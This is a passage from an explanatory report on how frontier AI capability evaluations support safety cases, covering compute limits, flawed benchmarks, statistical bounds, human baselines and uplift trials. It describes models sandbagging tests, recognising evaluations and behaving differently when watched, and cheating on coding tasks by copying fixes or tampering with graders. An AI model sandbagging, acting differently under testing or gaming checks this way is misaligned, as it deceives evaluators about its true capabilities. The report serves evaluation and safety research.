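McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much these limits matter. The researchers, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran up to twelve models on seven benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. They raised the token limits, had each model summarise its earlier work when it ran short of space, and let it submit new answers after a wrong one. Each model made five runs at every task under each set of conditions. On the five benchmarks outside hacking, the average gains over the usual limits were:

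| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

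The averages are rough, because the gains varied widely between models and the mathematics set had only 12 problems. But they show that the same limit can be more than enough for one test and far too low for another.

The hacking results matter most for a safety case. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit, so an attacker who used more tokens could probably have got more out of them. Newer models also solved harder tasks at high limits. A developer who keeps testing at last year's limit may therefore miss much of what a newer model can do.

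Feedback also helped the models. On Humanity's Last Exam, they gained 15.5 points when the testers told them whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points without that feedback. A hacker can often get this feedback by trying a break-in and seeing whether it works, but someone doing laboratory work may wait weeks to learn that a step has failed. Testers should give the model the feedback that a real attacker would have.

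The remedy is to keep raising the compute limit until the score levels off or the cost exceeds what the attacker could pay. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the full curve of scores against compute, because a single score doesn't show whether the model was still improving. Even a flat curve isn't conclusive, since a time limit or a poor scaffold can also flatten it.

Testers also need the right version of the model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for testing a version that almost never refuses, with the best available scaffolds. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also try fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, treats a capability claim that omits such details as a claim only about the configuration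 tested.

### Sandbagging

A model is sandbagging when it deliberately underperforms on a test. It might do this because a high score would lead its developer to restrict it. A developer could also cause sandbagging by accident, for instance by trying to remove a dangerous skill but only teaching the model to hide it. Letting a model use more tokens on a test won't help much if it is sandbagging.

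*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests. A red team at the AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic prepared five models. Two sandbagged on some of the tests. The other three were honest, but two of those had distracting habits, such as switching languages in the middle of an answer. A blue team then spent up to 160 working hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and would have cleared only one model for release, a sandbagger.

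In a second round, the blue team had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. It still classified only two of the five correctly. But the researchers found that training a sandbagging model on a single correct demonstration of a test task was enough to restore its full performance on that test. They don't recommend this as a way to detect sandbagging, because the same training sometimes raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging.

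Not knowing why a model's score rose after training is less of a problem for a safety case. A developer making an inability argument needs the model's best score, and can use the score after training. If an honest model improves with one demonstration, an attacker who can train the model could get the same improvement.

The remedy worked only when the demonstration came from the test in question, not when the model was trained on other tests. Someone must therefore already be able to do the task, so the remedy cannot be used for abilities that no human has, as Barnett and Thiergart point out. Taylor and colleagues also warn that their artificial sandbaggers may have been easier to restore than a model that sandbags without being made to. They studied only ten models, including five from a practice game, so they could not estimate how often the method would fail.

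### Test awareness

To underperform on tests but not in real use, a model must be able to tell the two apart. Some models do this well. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which nine frontier models tried to separate tests from real use in 1,000 transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents. Agents are models that carry out tasks with tools, as models do in most hacking tests.

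Models seem to become more aware of tests as they are trained. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, described an experimental training run in which the rate of test awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) also reports a rise in an open model, Olmo 3 32B. Another model checked Olmo's answers and found at least a weak sign of test awareness in 0.9 per cent of them before the later training stages and in 6.1 per cent after. The two studies used different tests, so their rates aren't comparable.

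Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test may not be enough, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In each of six models, Heidari and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that separated test prompts from real conversations better than chance. This pattern had almost no correlation with the models' written remarks about being tested. However, it may be a poor measure of awareness, since for most of the models a random pattern matched the remarks about as well.

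Recognising a test doesn't by itself lower a model's score, and most students try harder when they know they are sitting an exam. Awareness is a bigger problem for tests of how a model tends to behave than for tests of what it can do, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model too often mentioned that it was being tested.

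For capability tests, training the model on a correct demonstration can also help here, because it may bring out the ability even if the model recognises the test. Developers can also make their tests more realistic and check whether the score changes. Suppose Kestrel solves 22 of 100 obvious hacking exercises, but 35 when the testers present the same tasks as routine security work for a customer. The company should use the higher score in its safety case and investigate what caused the difference. *EvalDetectBench* includes software for measuring how easily models recognise a given test, so a developer can find out which of its tests most need disguising.

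### Faulty and leaked test items

The best recent evidence on faulty tests comes from programming. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects. For each one, the model writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. OpenAI had described tracking this kind of ability as an important part of its Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent. In 35.5 per cent of the problems, the hidden tests required details that the model had no way of knowing. One test, for example, required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description had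 left out. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

The flawed problems make up about 16 per cent of the set. A model that solved every fair problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84 per cent, and the best score at the time was 80.9 per cent. Progress had slowed in the previous six months, perhaps partly because few fair problems were left to solve.

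OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had seen test material during training. It used GPT-5 to prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description.

Leaked answers make a model look more capable than it is, and overly strict tests make it look less capable. Overly strict tests are usually the greater danger to an inability argument. Suppose Kestrel solves 22 of 100 tasks, below the threshold of 40, and the company then learns that 30 of the tasks it failed have tests that reject correct solutions. Kestrel may have solved as many as 52. The company should therefore inspect the failures first, as OpenAI did. But leaked answers can hide progress if an older model had seen them and its successor had not.

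Replacing a faulty benchmark doesn't always help. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 of the tasks as suspect. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the whole set was broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on LessWrong, reports a separate audit that put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 per cent.

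The best model's score of 80.3 per cent is itself suspicious. The engineers judged 34.1 per cent of the tasks broken. In 9.4 per cent of all tasks, the main fault was that the tests checked too little, so incomplete fixes could pass. In another 25 per cent or so, the fault should mostly have made the task harder to pass. A model that failed those and passed everything else would score about 75 per cent. Either the engineers were too harsh, or models were passing tests that a correct solution would often fail. Copying would explain how models passed such tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

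OpenAI warns that flaws like these can distort safety cases, and now favours tasks that experts write privately for testing. Business Standard reports that Anthropic recommended new and varied test material in a November 2026 paper. Anthropic also warned that models can pass by finding shortcuts when the test environment exposes the answers.

### Too few trials

Suppose the testers let Kestrel try 50 times to break into a simulated hospital network, and it fails every time. Its true chance of success may still be well above zero. If the chance on each attempt is p, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)^50. The usual approach is to ask how high p could be before such a result became surprising, with surprising defined as a chance below 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)^50 = 0.05 gives

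p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

This is the 95 per cent upper bound. After 50 failures, the company can be 95 per cent confident that Kestrel succeeds in no more than 5.8 per cent of attempts. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot testing, gives the same formula and an approximation, 3 divided by the number of trials.

The company tested Kestrel 50 times without a successful attack, but it still can't rule out that a persistent attacker would almost certainly get in. The tests only bound the success rate at 5.8 per cent per attempt. At that rate, an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of failing 50 times in a row, and a 0.25 per cent chance (0.05 squared) of failing 100 times in a row. An attacker who made 100 attempts would therefore have a 99.75 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

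| Trials, all failures | Upper bound per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.75% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 44% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 13% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

To keep the last figure to 5 per cent, the company needs about 58 failed trials for every attempt the attacker can make. Few tests are that large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes similar calculations for sets of harmful requests that developers use to test whether a model refuses. A model that complies with one request in a thousand has a 73 per cent chance of refusing all 313 requests in a set. Testers would need almost 3,000 requests to bring that chance below 5 per cent, but the largest of the eight sets in the review has 2,100.

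All these figures assume that the trials are independent, meaning that each has the same chance of success and the result of one does not affect another. Suppose the 50 trials were ten runs at each of five tasks, and Kestrel failed one task because a tool was missing. It would have failed all ten runs for the same reason, so the testers would have learned little from the last nine. If runs at the same task always turn out alike, the company has only five independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 5.8 to 45 per cent. The attacker's attempts may not be independent either, because a hacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt.

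Published results often omit information needed for this calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined reported zero or near-zero results, one from each developer. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs at one task. Anthropic's was a count of tasks, each attempted 30 times, and in the Gemini report the number of attempts ranged from 5 to 30 depending on the task. None of these counts can be used directly in the formula. The sample is too small to show how common the problem is.

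Testers can learn more from each failure by recording how far the model got. McFadyen and colleagues did this with The Last Ones, a simulated attack in 32 steps. A model that reaches step 30 in every run is much more worrying than one that always stops at step 3, although both have a success rate of zero. Turning such records into a bound requires further assumptions. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) calculates how many attempts an agent can have at a multi-step task before the risk becomes too high, and warns that this number can change substantially under different assumptions.

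The testers may also have missed whole types of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) studies how to put an upper bound on the chance of meeting a type that nobody has seen. One useful clue is the number of types that testers have seen exactly once, because testers who keep finding new types have probably missed others. But such a bound only holds if later use resembles the test sessions, and an attacker will deliberately look for unusual ones.

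### Can a test set an upper limit?

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluations establish a lower bound on what a model can do, and that more thorough testing can't solve this problem because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have reached the upper bound. Another scaffold or more training might turn a failure into a success. A model can also learn from material in its prompt, so one that narrowly fails at each part of a task might manage all of them after reading the right documents.

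An earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), sets out what a developer must assume to infer safety from test results. For a model that already exists, these assumptions are much the same as those about risk models, proxy tasks and elicitation in the cyber case. Claims about future models require further assumptions, for example that warning signs will appear before the dangerous ability does, and early enough for someone to notice them. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify these assumptions, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate.

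The best reply is that a safety case needs only a justified limit on what a stated attacker could get a model to do over a stated period, not on everything the model could ever do. If the company claims only that Kestrel won't turn a non-expert with $1,000 into a capable hacker in the next six months, its testers have to get more out of Kestrel than that person could. Barnett and Thiergart accept much of this, writing that for misuse, evaluators need to consider only the abilities that people can bring out.

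*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how developers can put this into practice. Like Goemans and colleagues, the report has developers match elicitation to the attacker and allow for later improvements. Developers can also choose a test that gives stronger evidence. Comparing the model with an older one on standard benchmarks takes the fewest resources. A bottleneck assessment tests a particular skill that experts think an attacker would need, so it depends on their judgement. In a threat simulation, people attempt a large part of the harmful activity in a safe form, with and without the model. The Frontier Model Forum considers this the most direct measure of risk, but still advises caution when the result is negative, because the study may have been too small or the scenario slightly wrong.

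The reply works well when the attackers are amateurs who reach the model through the company's servers, because the testers can use a version that doesn't refuse and can train it further, and these attackers can do neither. But if someone steals the weights or the company publishes them, attackers can do both. The reply is weaker when the attacker is a hostile government, whose methods the testers may not know. Even an amateur may combine Kestrel with another company's model that is good at what Kestrel does badly, and evaluators usually test one model at a time.

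When a model acts on its own, the developer can't limit the claim to what a particular attacker could elicit, because the model might use abilities that no tester has found. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently justify assuming that tests have elicited all of the model's abilities in this case, and the evidence on sandbagging supports them. Low scores can therefore support a limited claim about misuse, but a claim that a model could do no harm by itself needs additional evidence.

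### What to report about each test

For each test, a safety case should report:

- the claim that the test supports, including the attacker, their resources and the period
- the version of the model, and whether it could still refuse
- the tools, training, tokens, attempts and feedback it had, and whether its score was still rising at the limit
- its score before and after training on correct demonstrations
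- how often it recognised the test, and how the testers measured this
- how many of its failures the testers inspected, how many of those tasks were faulty, and whether it could have seen the answers
- the number of different tasks, the runs at each, the successes, and the upper bound for the number of attempts an attacker could make
- the date or event after which the result no longer counts.

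## The baselines that give a score its meaning

Kestrel, the hypothetical model, solved 22 of 100 hacking tasks. This score supported releasing it only because apprentices in cybersecurity had solved 40 of the same tasks. If the apprentices had solved 20, the same score would have been a reason not to release it. A developer can test a model correctly and still reach the wrong verdict if it compares the score with the wrong baseline.

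Developers use four kinds of baseline, and each supports a different claim.

| Baseline | What the developer compares | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Human performance | The model's score and people's scores on the same tasks | The model is below the level of a stated group of people |
| Control group | People working with the model and people working without it | The model gives such people no more than a stated amount of help |
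| Earlier models | The new model and an old one on the same test | The new model is no better at this than one already in use |
| Normal rate of a behaviour | How often the model does something and how often it usually happens | The model does this no more often than usual |

### People on the same tasks

A human baseline is expensive because it requires recruiting and paying people who can do the task, and giving them the same conditions as the model. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems plan experiments, recruited 24 researchers with direct experience of the subjects and paid each one to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two people then attempted each task, with the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant as the models. The best human attempt became the baseline.

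A baseline that uses the best attempt rises with the number of people who try. Using the best attempt is cautious when claiming that AI has overtaken experts but lenient in a safety case, because a developer who compares its model with the best of ten experts is more likely to find it "below expert level" than one who uses the best of two.

The choice of people matters just as much. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. That sample suits a general claim about human-level ability, but most such adults would fail a virology test, so a model could beat them and still be useless to an attacker. A safety case has to take its comparison group from its threat model, so a developer claiming that Kestrel cannot do an apprentice's work has to compare it with apprentices.

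A baseline also needs enough participants. The panel of virologists behind Kestrel's warning level in biology averaged 70 per cent. Suppose the panel had 12 members and their scores had a standard deviation of 10 points. The average for all such virologists could then plausibly be from 64 to 76 per cent. Kestrel's own score had a similar margin of error, so the company was comparing two uncertain numbers. It would need about four times as many virologists to halve the panel's margin.

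Published guidance on this exists. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what a developer should report about a human baseline in chemical and biological tests:

- how many people took part, what qualified them, and how the developer recruited them
- their scores, with a margin of error
- any differences between their test and the model's
- how the developer got them to perform at their best.

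They add that developers should ideally calculate the sample size in advance. Their example paragraph describes 15 invented experts who average 62 per cent, and even in that example the margin is about ten points either way.

Unequal time can also distort a comparison. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models outscored experts without them on three of four biology tests. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The paper describes the novices' time as ample, and if they had longer on these questions, some of their lead came from the extra time.

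Long tasks are the hardest to baseline. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Any error in the human times therefore directly affects the model's score. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a revision that raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, while the number of those with measured human times fell from six to five. METR uses estimates for the other 26.

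The measured times may be wrong in either direction. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says they probably overstate how long an expert would need, because METR's testers know less about a task's background than a professional doing it at work. But the times may also be too short, because METR averages only the successful attempts. A review of its original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, mentions that testers who ran out of time after eight hours counted as failures. Suppose three testers finish a task in 5, 6 and 7 hours, and three others would have needed 12, 14 and 16. By METR's method, the average of the successes is 5.9 hours, but the average for all six would have been 9.1. Times that are too short make a model's horizon look shorter than it is, which is the more dangerous mistake in a safety case.

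The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* gives an extreme example of how much a score can depend on the human testers. It compares Claude Opus 4.5 with METR's testers using a different method from METR's and gets the figure in its title, over 800,000 years. If better-motivated testers would have done about twice as well on the longest tasks, the same method gives 35.9 minutes. The post warns against taking the larger figure literally and concludes that METR needs better human baselines.

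### People without the model

A model can outscore experts on a test and still be little help to a beginner. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems, the leading model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists, according to Zhang and colleagues. To find out how much a model helps people, a developer needs a control group that attempts the same work without it. If the developer assigns the model at random, the two groups should be alike in other respects.

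Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked through tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. All participants had four hours of training in using language models beforehand, but nobody taught them biology. They had to work out a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked.

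The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group they came from. Four people with language models (5.2 per cent) and five people with only the internet (6.6 per cent) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

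Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks, which also included pipetting and measuring RNA. They estimated that language models multiplied the success rate by about 1.4 on a typical task of this kind (interval 0.74 to 2.62) and by 1.32 on the three core tasks together (interval 0.69 to 2.35).

This result does not rule out uplift. If two more people in the language-model group had finished, that group would have come out ahead. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of participants succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without, and the group with models succeeded about six days earlier. When the researchers split the tasks into 22 smaller steps,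 the completion rate was higher with models for 21 of them.

The results don't establish "dangerous uplift" either. All three intervals include 1, the value for no effect. Even if the estimate of 1.32 is right, completion of the core tasks would rise only from 6.6 to about 9 per cent. Whether that is dangerous depends on how many people try and what else they would have to do. The participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or join the separate tasks into one continuous project.

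The trial is most useful to a safety case for the upper limit it puts on how much the models helped. If the statistical model is sound, language models from mid-2025 are unlikely to have multiplied novices' success on a typical task by more than about 2.6. That would help a developer whose threshold was a fivefold increase, but not one whose threshold was a doubling. The limit applies only to the models and people tested, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating it as a worst case, since models and users have both been improving.

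### How many people a trial needs

Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people in each group. They expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the language-model group to finish the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12 and 27 per cent for the two groups. The true rates were much lower, and a trial needs more people when success is rarer.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model doubles the completion rate, from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if the model has no effect, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the doubling if it is real. A standard approximation for the number of people in each group is

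n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it. The figure 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. With p₁ = 0.066 and p₂ = 0.132,

n = 7.84 × 0.1762 / 0.004356 ≈ 317.

That is about four times the size of the groups in the trial. Smaller effects take far more people.

| Completion rate with the model | Increase over 6.6% | People in each group |
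|---|---|---|
| 9.2% | 1.4 times | about 1,640 |
| 13.2% | 2 times | about 317 |
| 19.8% | 3 times | about 99 |

Participants in the Boston-area trial attended an average of 37 sessions each, for a total of about 22,600 hours of laboratory time. Two groups of 317 participants would need about 94,000 hours.

Few studies come close to this. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of uplift studies, mostly randomised trials. The 16 studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000.

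A developer can run a study with fewer participants by measuring an easier step. It would need about 200 people in each group to detect a rise in cell-culture success from 55.3 to 68.8 per cent, which is only a 1.24-fold increase. But cell culture is just one step in producing a virus, so the developer would have to argue separately that help with it matters to an attacker.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects this whole way of planning, arguing that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies. It holds that regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes or no, and gain more from a detailed description of how AI changes what people do. Such a description can show a developer where novices get stuck and which risk models to write. But a threshold framework requires a yes or no, and a developer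 who claims that uplift is below some level has to quantify how much uplift the study could have missed.

### What the control group may use

An uplift figure depends on what the people without the model have instead. In the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, some control groups had basic internet search, while others could consult human experts. The more help a developer gives its control group, the smaller the uplift tends to look.

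An exception in Zhang and colleagues' results shows how this may happen. They gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Across all eight, access to language models raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. (The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio; the ratio of accuracies is about 3.5.) Novices with models did better on seven sets, but on the eighth, a long virology task, they scored 0.534 and the control group scored 0.582. The researchers had given participants the key scientific paper for that task, so the control group did not have to find it, a step a model might have helped with.

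Zhang et al. and Hong et al. tested several of the same models, but the computer study found a large uplift and the laboratory study could not establish any. Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks, since answering a question about cell culture is different from keeping cells alive. Both groups in the laboratory study named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A developer shouldn't use the laboratory result to argue that its model gives no help with planning, or the computer result to argue that novices can now make viruses.

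Keeping AI away from a control group is also getting harder. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that patients in a drug trial probably can't get the drug on their own, whereas anyone with a browser can open a chatbot. When people in the control group cheat by using AI, the uplift looks smaller. Hong and colleagues blocked language models on the devices and the network, and only 4 of the 76 people in their control group later reported using AI for the study.

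Researchers also can't recruit real terrorists for these trials, so they use students or professionals, whose motives and persistence may be different. People who have never used a chatbot may get little from one at first but much more after six months of practice. The model may change as well. One team preparing a cybersecurity study found that a model refused more requests after an update. In the laboratory trial, participants gained access to GPT-5 about two weeks before it ended. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers 33 guidelines for such trials, adapted from medicine, economics and other fields that have run them for longer.

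### Earlier models on the same test

Running an old model on a new model's test takes computing time but no participants. If Kestrel scores no higher than a model that has been on sale for a year without known harm, the company can argue that Kestrel adds little to the danger. The argument depends on the older model's record, which covers only the setting where the company sold it. A record of no harm behind strict filters gives no assurance about a similar model with published weights.

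The comparison is fair only if both models had the same help during testing. METR ran the same models on the same tasks in two testing systems and found that two of the models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher in one system. o3's time horizon was 94 minutes in that system and 78 minutes in the other. A score from old testing software is therefore a poor substitute for rerunning the model, though developers cannot always rerun a model they have retired.

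McCaslin and colleagues mention companies that compared their models with competitors' outdated scores to make their own look better. In a safety case, a developer instead gains when the older model looks strong, because the new one then seems to add less. A reviewer should check that the developer didn't work harder to get high scores from the old model than from the new one.

Comparing each model only with the one before can also hide a large change. Suppose every new model multiplies novices' chance of success by 1.3. A developer who judges each step separately may call all of them minor, but after five models the chance is 3.7 times what it was. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this the "boiling frog" problem. Comparing every model with a fixed reference point, such as the tools of 2021 in OpenAI's framework, avoids it. But few people still work as they did in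 2021, so a control group that has to do so becomes more artificial every year. Human trials are also slow and expensive to repeat, so a developer with a new model may have to rely on a trial of an old one.

### The normal rate of a behaviour

Claims about what a model tends to do need another kind of baseline. Suppose Kestrel works as a coding agent, and reviewers find that it broke a rule in 12 of 4,000 sessions, for instance by opening files outside its project. To judge whether this rate of 0.3 per cent is alarming or ordinary, the company needs to know how often the previous model, or a human programmer with the same access, breaks a rule in the same kind of work.

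To build this baseline, the company has to define the behaviour, collect sessions from ordinary work, and have people or another model review them. Sessions with an AI agent are much cheaper than laboratory volunteers, but measuring rare behaviour requires many of them. By the formula above, detecting a doubling from 0.3 to 0.6 per cent takes about 7,800 sessions from each model.

The count also depends on how many violations the monitor catches. If Kestrel breaks rules in 0.3 per cent of sessions and the company's monitor catches 60 per cent of cases, the recorded rate is 0.18 per cent. With a monitor that catches 90 per cent, the recorded rate rises to 0.27 per cent, although Kestrel's behaviour hasn't changed. The company should run the new monitor on the old sessions before it concludes anything from the rise. A change in the agent's work can also mislead the company, since an agent that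 moves from editing documents to managing servers will have more rules to break.

Even a sound baseline supports only a claim about frequency. Kestrel might break rules half as often as its predecessor but do far more damage when it does, so the company should record how serious each case was. The company also has to argue separately that the baseline rate is acceptable, because the previous model may already have been breaking too many rules.

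### Claims with and without a baseline

A missing baseline is a bigger problem for a claim of safety than for a claim of danger. A developer needs no baseline to report that its model completed a particular attack or failed at it. OpenAI, for example, could report Astra's browser attack without knowing how many people could have done the same. But to conclude from a failure that its model is safe, a developer would usually have to show that the model falls short of some group of people or adds little to what they can already do.

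McCaslin and colleagues ask developers without a human baseline to explain why they have none and to offer another comparison. Such a partial baseline can support limited claims. For example, if every estimated human time in METR's set of tasks were double the true time, a model credited with eight hours of skilled work could do only four. The claim that its horizon is twice as long as its predecessor's would still be correct, since the error affects both models equally.

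| Claim | Baseline it needs |
|---|---|
| The model completed this attack | None |
| The model failed at this attack 50 times | None |
| The new model scores no higher than the old one on this test | The old model, rerun with the same help |
| The model scores below cybersecurity apprentices on these tasks | Enough apprentices, with the same time and tools |
| The model no more than doubles novices' success at this task | A control group large enough to set that limit |
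| The risk of catastrophe is no higher than before the model | The risk before the model, which nobody has measured |

The public most wants to hear the last claim, and early policies depended on something like it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, quotes Anthropic's first policy, which defined a catastrophe as devastation that a model directly causes and that "wouldn't have occurred without it". Applying that definition requires knowing what would have happened without the model. Kasirzadeh adds that the definition overlooks harm that a model contributes to indirectly.

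We can't get the missing number from history. If a certain kind of attack has not happened in twenty years, its yearly chance could be as high as about 14 per cent, by the same calculation that applies to a run of failed tests. A model could raise the chance from 1 to 10 per cent a year, and an estimate based on the record before its release would be too imprecise to reveal the change.

Uplift trials don't fill the gap, because each one covers a particular route to harm at a particular time. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that a trial measures how well people use a model now, while a company deciding whether to launch it needs to know how well they will use it after several years of practice. The company can claim at most that it found no uplift above a stated size on the routes it tested, among people like those who took part.

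## Choosing the metric on which a threshold is set

Suppose half of the 100 hacking tasks used to test Kestrel take a skilled person less than an hour, and the other half take most of a day. Kestrel solves 20 of the short tasks and 2 of the long ones. The apprentices in cybersecurity solve 18 of the short tasks and 22 of the long ones. On the whole set, Kestrel scores 22 against the apprentices' 40, so the company can release it with ordinary protections. If the company had written only short tasks, Kestrel would have outscored the apprentices 20 to 18, and the same threshold, "as good as an apprentice", would have required more safeguards.

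The model and the apprentices stayed the same, but the verdict changed because the company measured something else. The choice of metric can matter even more when a company sets its threshold on task length, a combined index, the speed of AI research or perplexity rather than on a success rate.

### Task success rate

A model that completes k of n attempted tasks has a success rate of k/n. Anyone can check this figure and use it without a theory of intelligence. It suits narrow claims, for instance that Kestrel completed fewer than 40 per cent of a stated set of tasks on a stated budget.

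A success rate is poorly suited to claims beyond the tasks tested, because the company chose the mix of tasks. It also can't distinguish between strong models once they all score near the maximum.

Scores also depend on computing power. Kestrel's score doubled when a second team spent more on each task, so the same model would fall below a 40 per cent threshold in one test and above it in the other. Noam Brown, a research scientist at OpenAI, argues in a podcast summarised in Web Directions' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* that evaluators should plot performance against the computing budget or set an explicit limit. A threshold should therefore specify the computing budget.

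### Time horizon

METR's time horizon puts tasks of different lengths on one scale. To find it, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's results, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 1 for short tasks to near 0 for long ones:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, p(t) is the model's chance of completing it, β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p(t) is one half, which is why METR calls h the 50 per cent time horizon.

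Suppose Kestrel has a horizon of 8 hours and β is 0.6. It then has a 65 per cent chance of completing a 4-hour task and a 35 per cent chance of completing a 16-hour task. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. Kestrel's 80 per cent horizon is 1.6 hours, and its 10 per cent horizon is about 101 hours.

Businesses that want to hand work to an agent care about the 80 per cent figure, or a stricter one. For a safety case about hacking, the 10 per cent figure may matter more, because an attacker who can try twenty times doesn't need a reliable tool. But it is also the hardest to measure, since it usually lies beyond the longest tasks in the test.

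A time horizon can support a claim that a model is unlikely to carry out a long project without help, such as a break-in that would take a skilled team a month. It provides little evidence about how much the model's advice could help someone. A virologist might need one minute to explain why a cell culture died, and that explanation could save a novice three weeks. The metric also uses task length as a proxy for difficulty, which may work for people but not for a model. Any errors in the human task times also carry over into the metric.

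### Three horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR published estimates of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how METR scored cheating. A model cheats when it passes a task in a way the task's author didn't intend, for example by finding the answer file or tampering with the program that marks the work.

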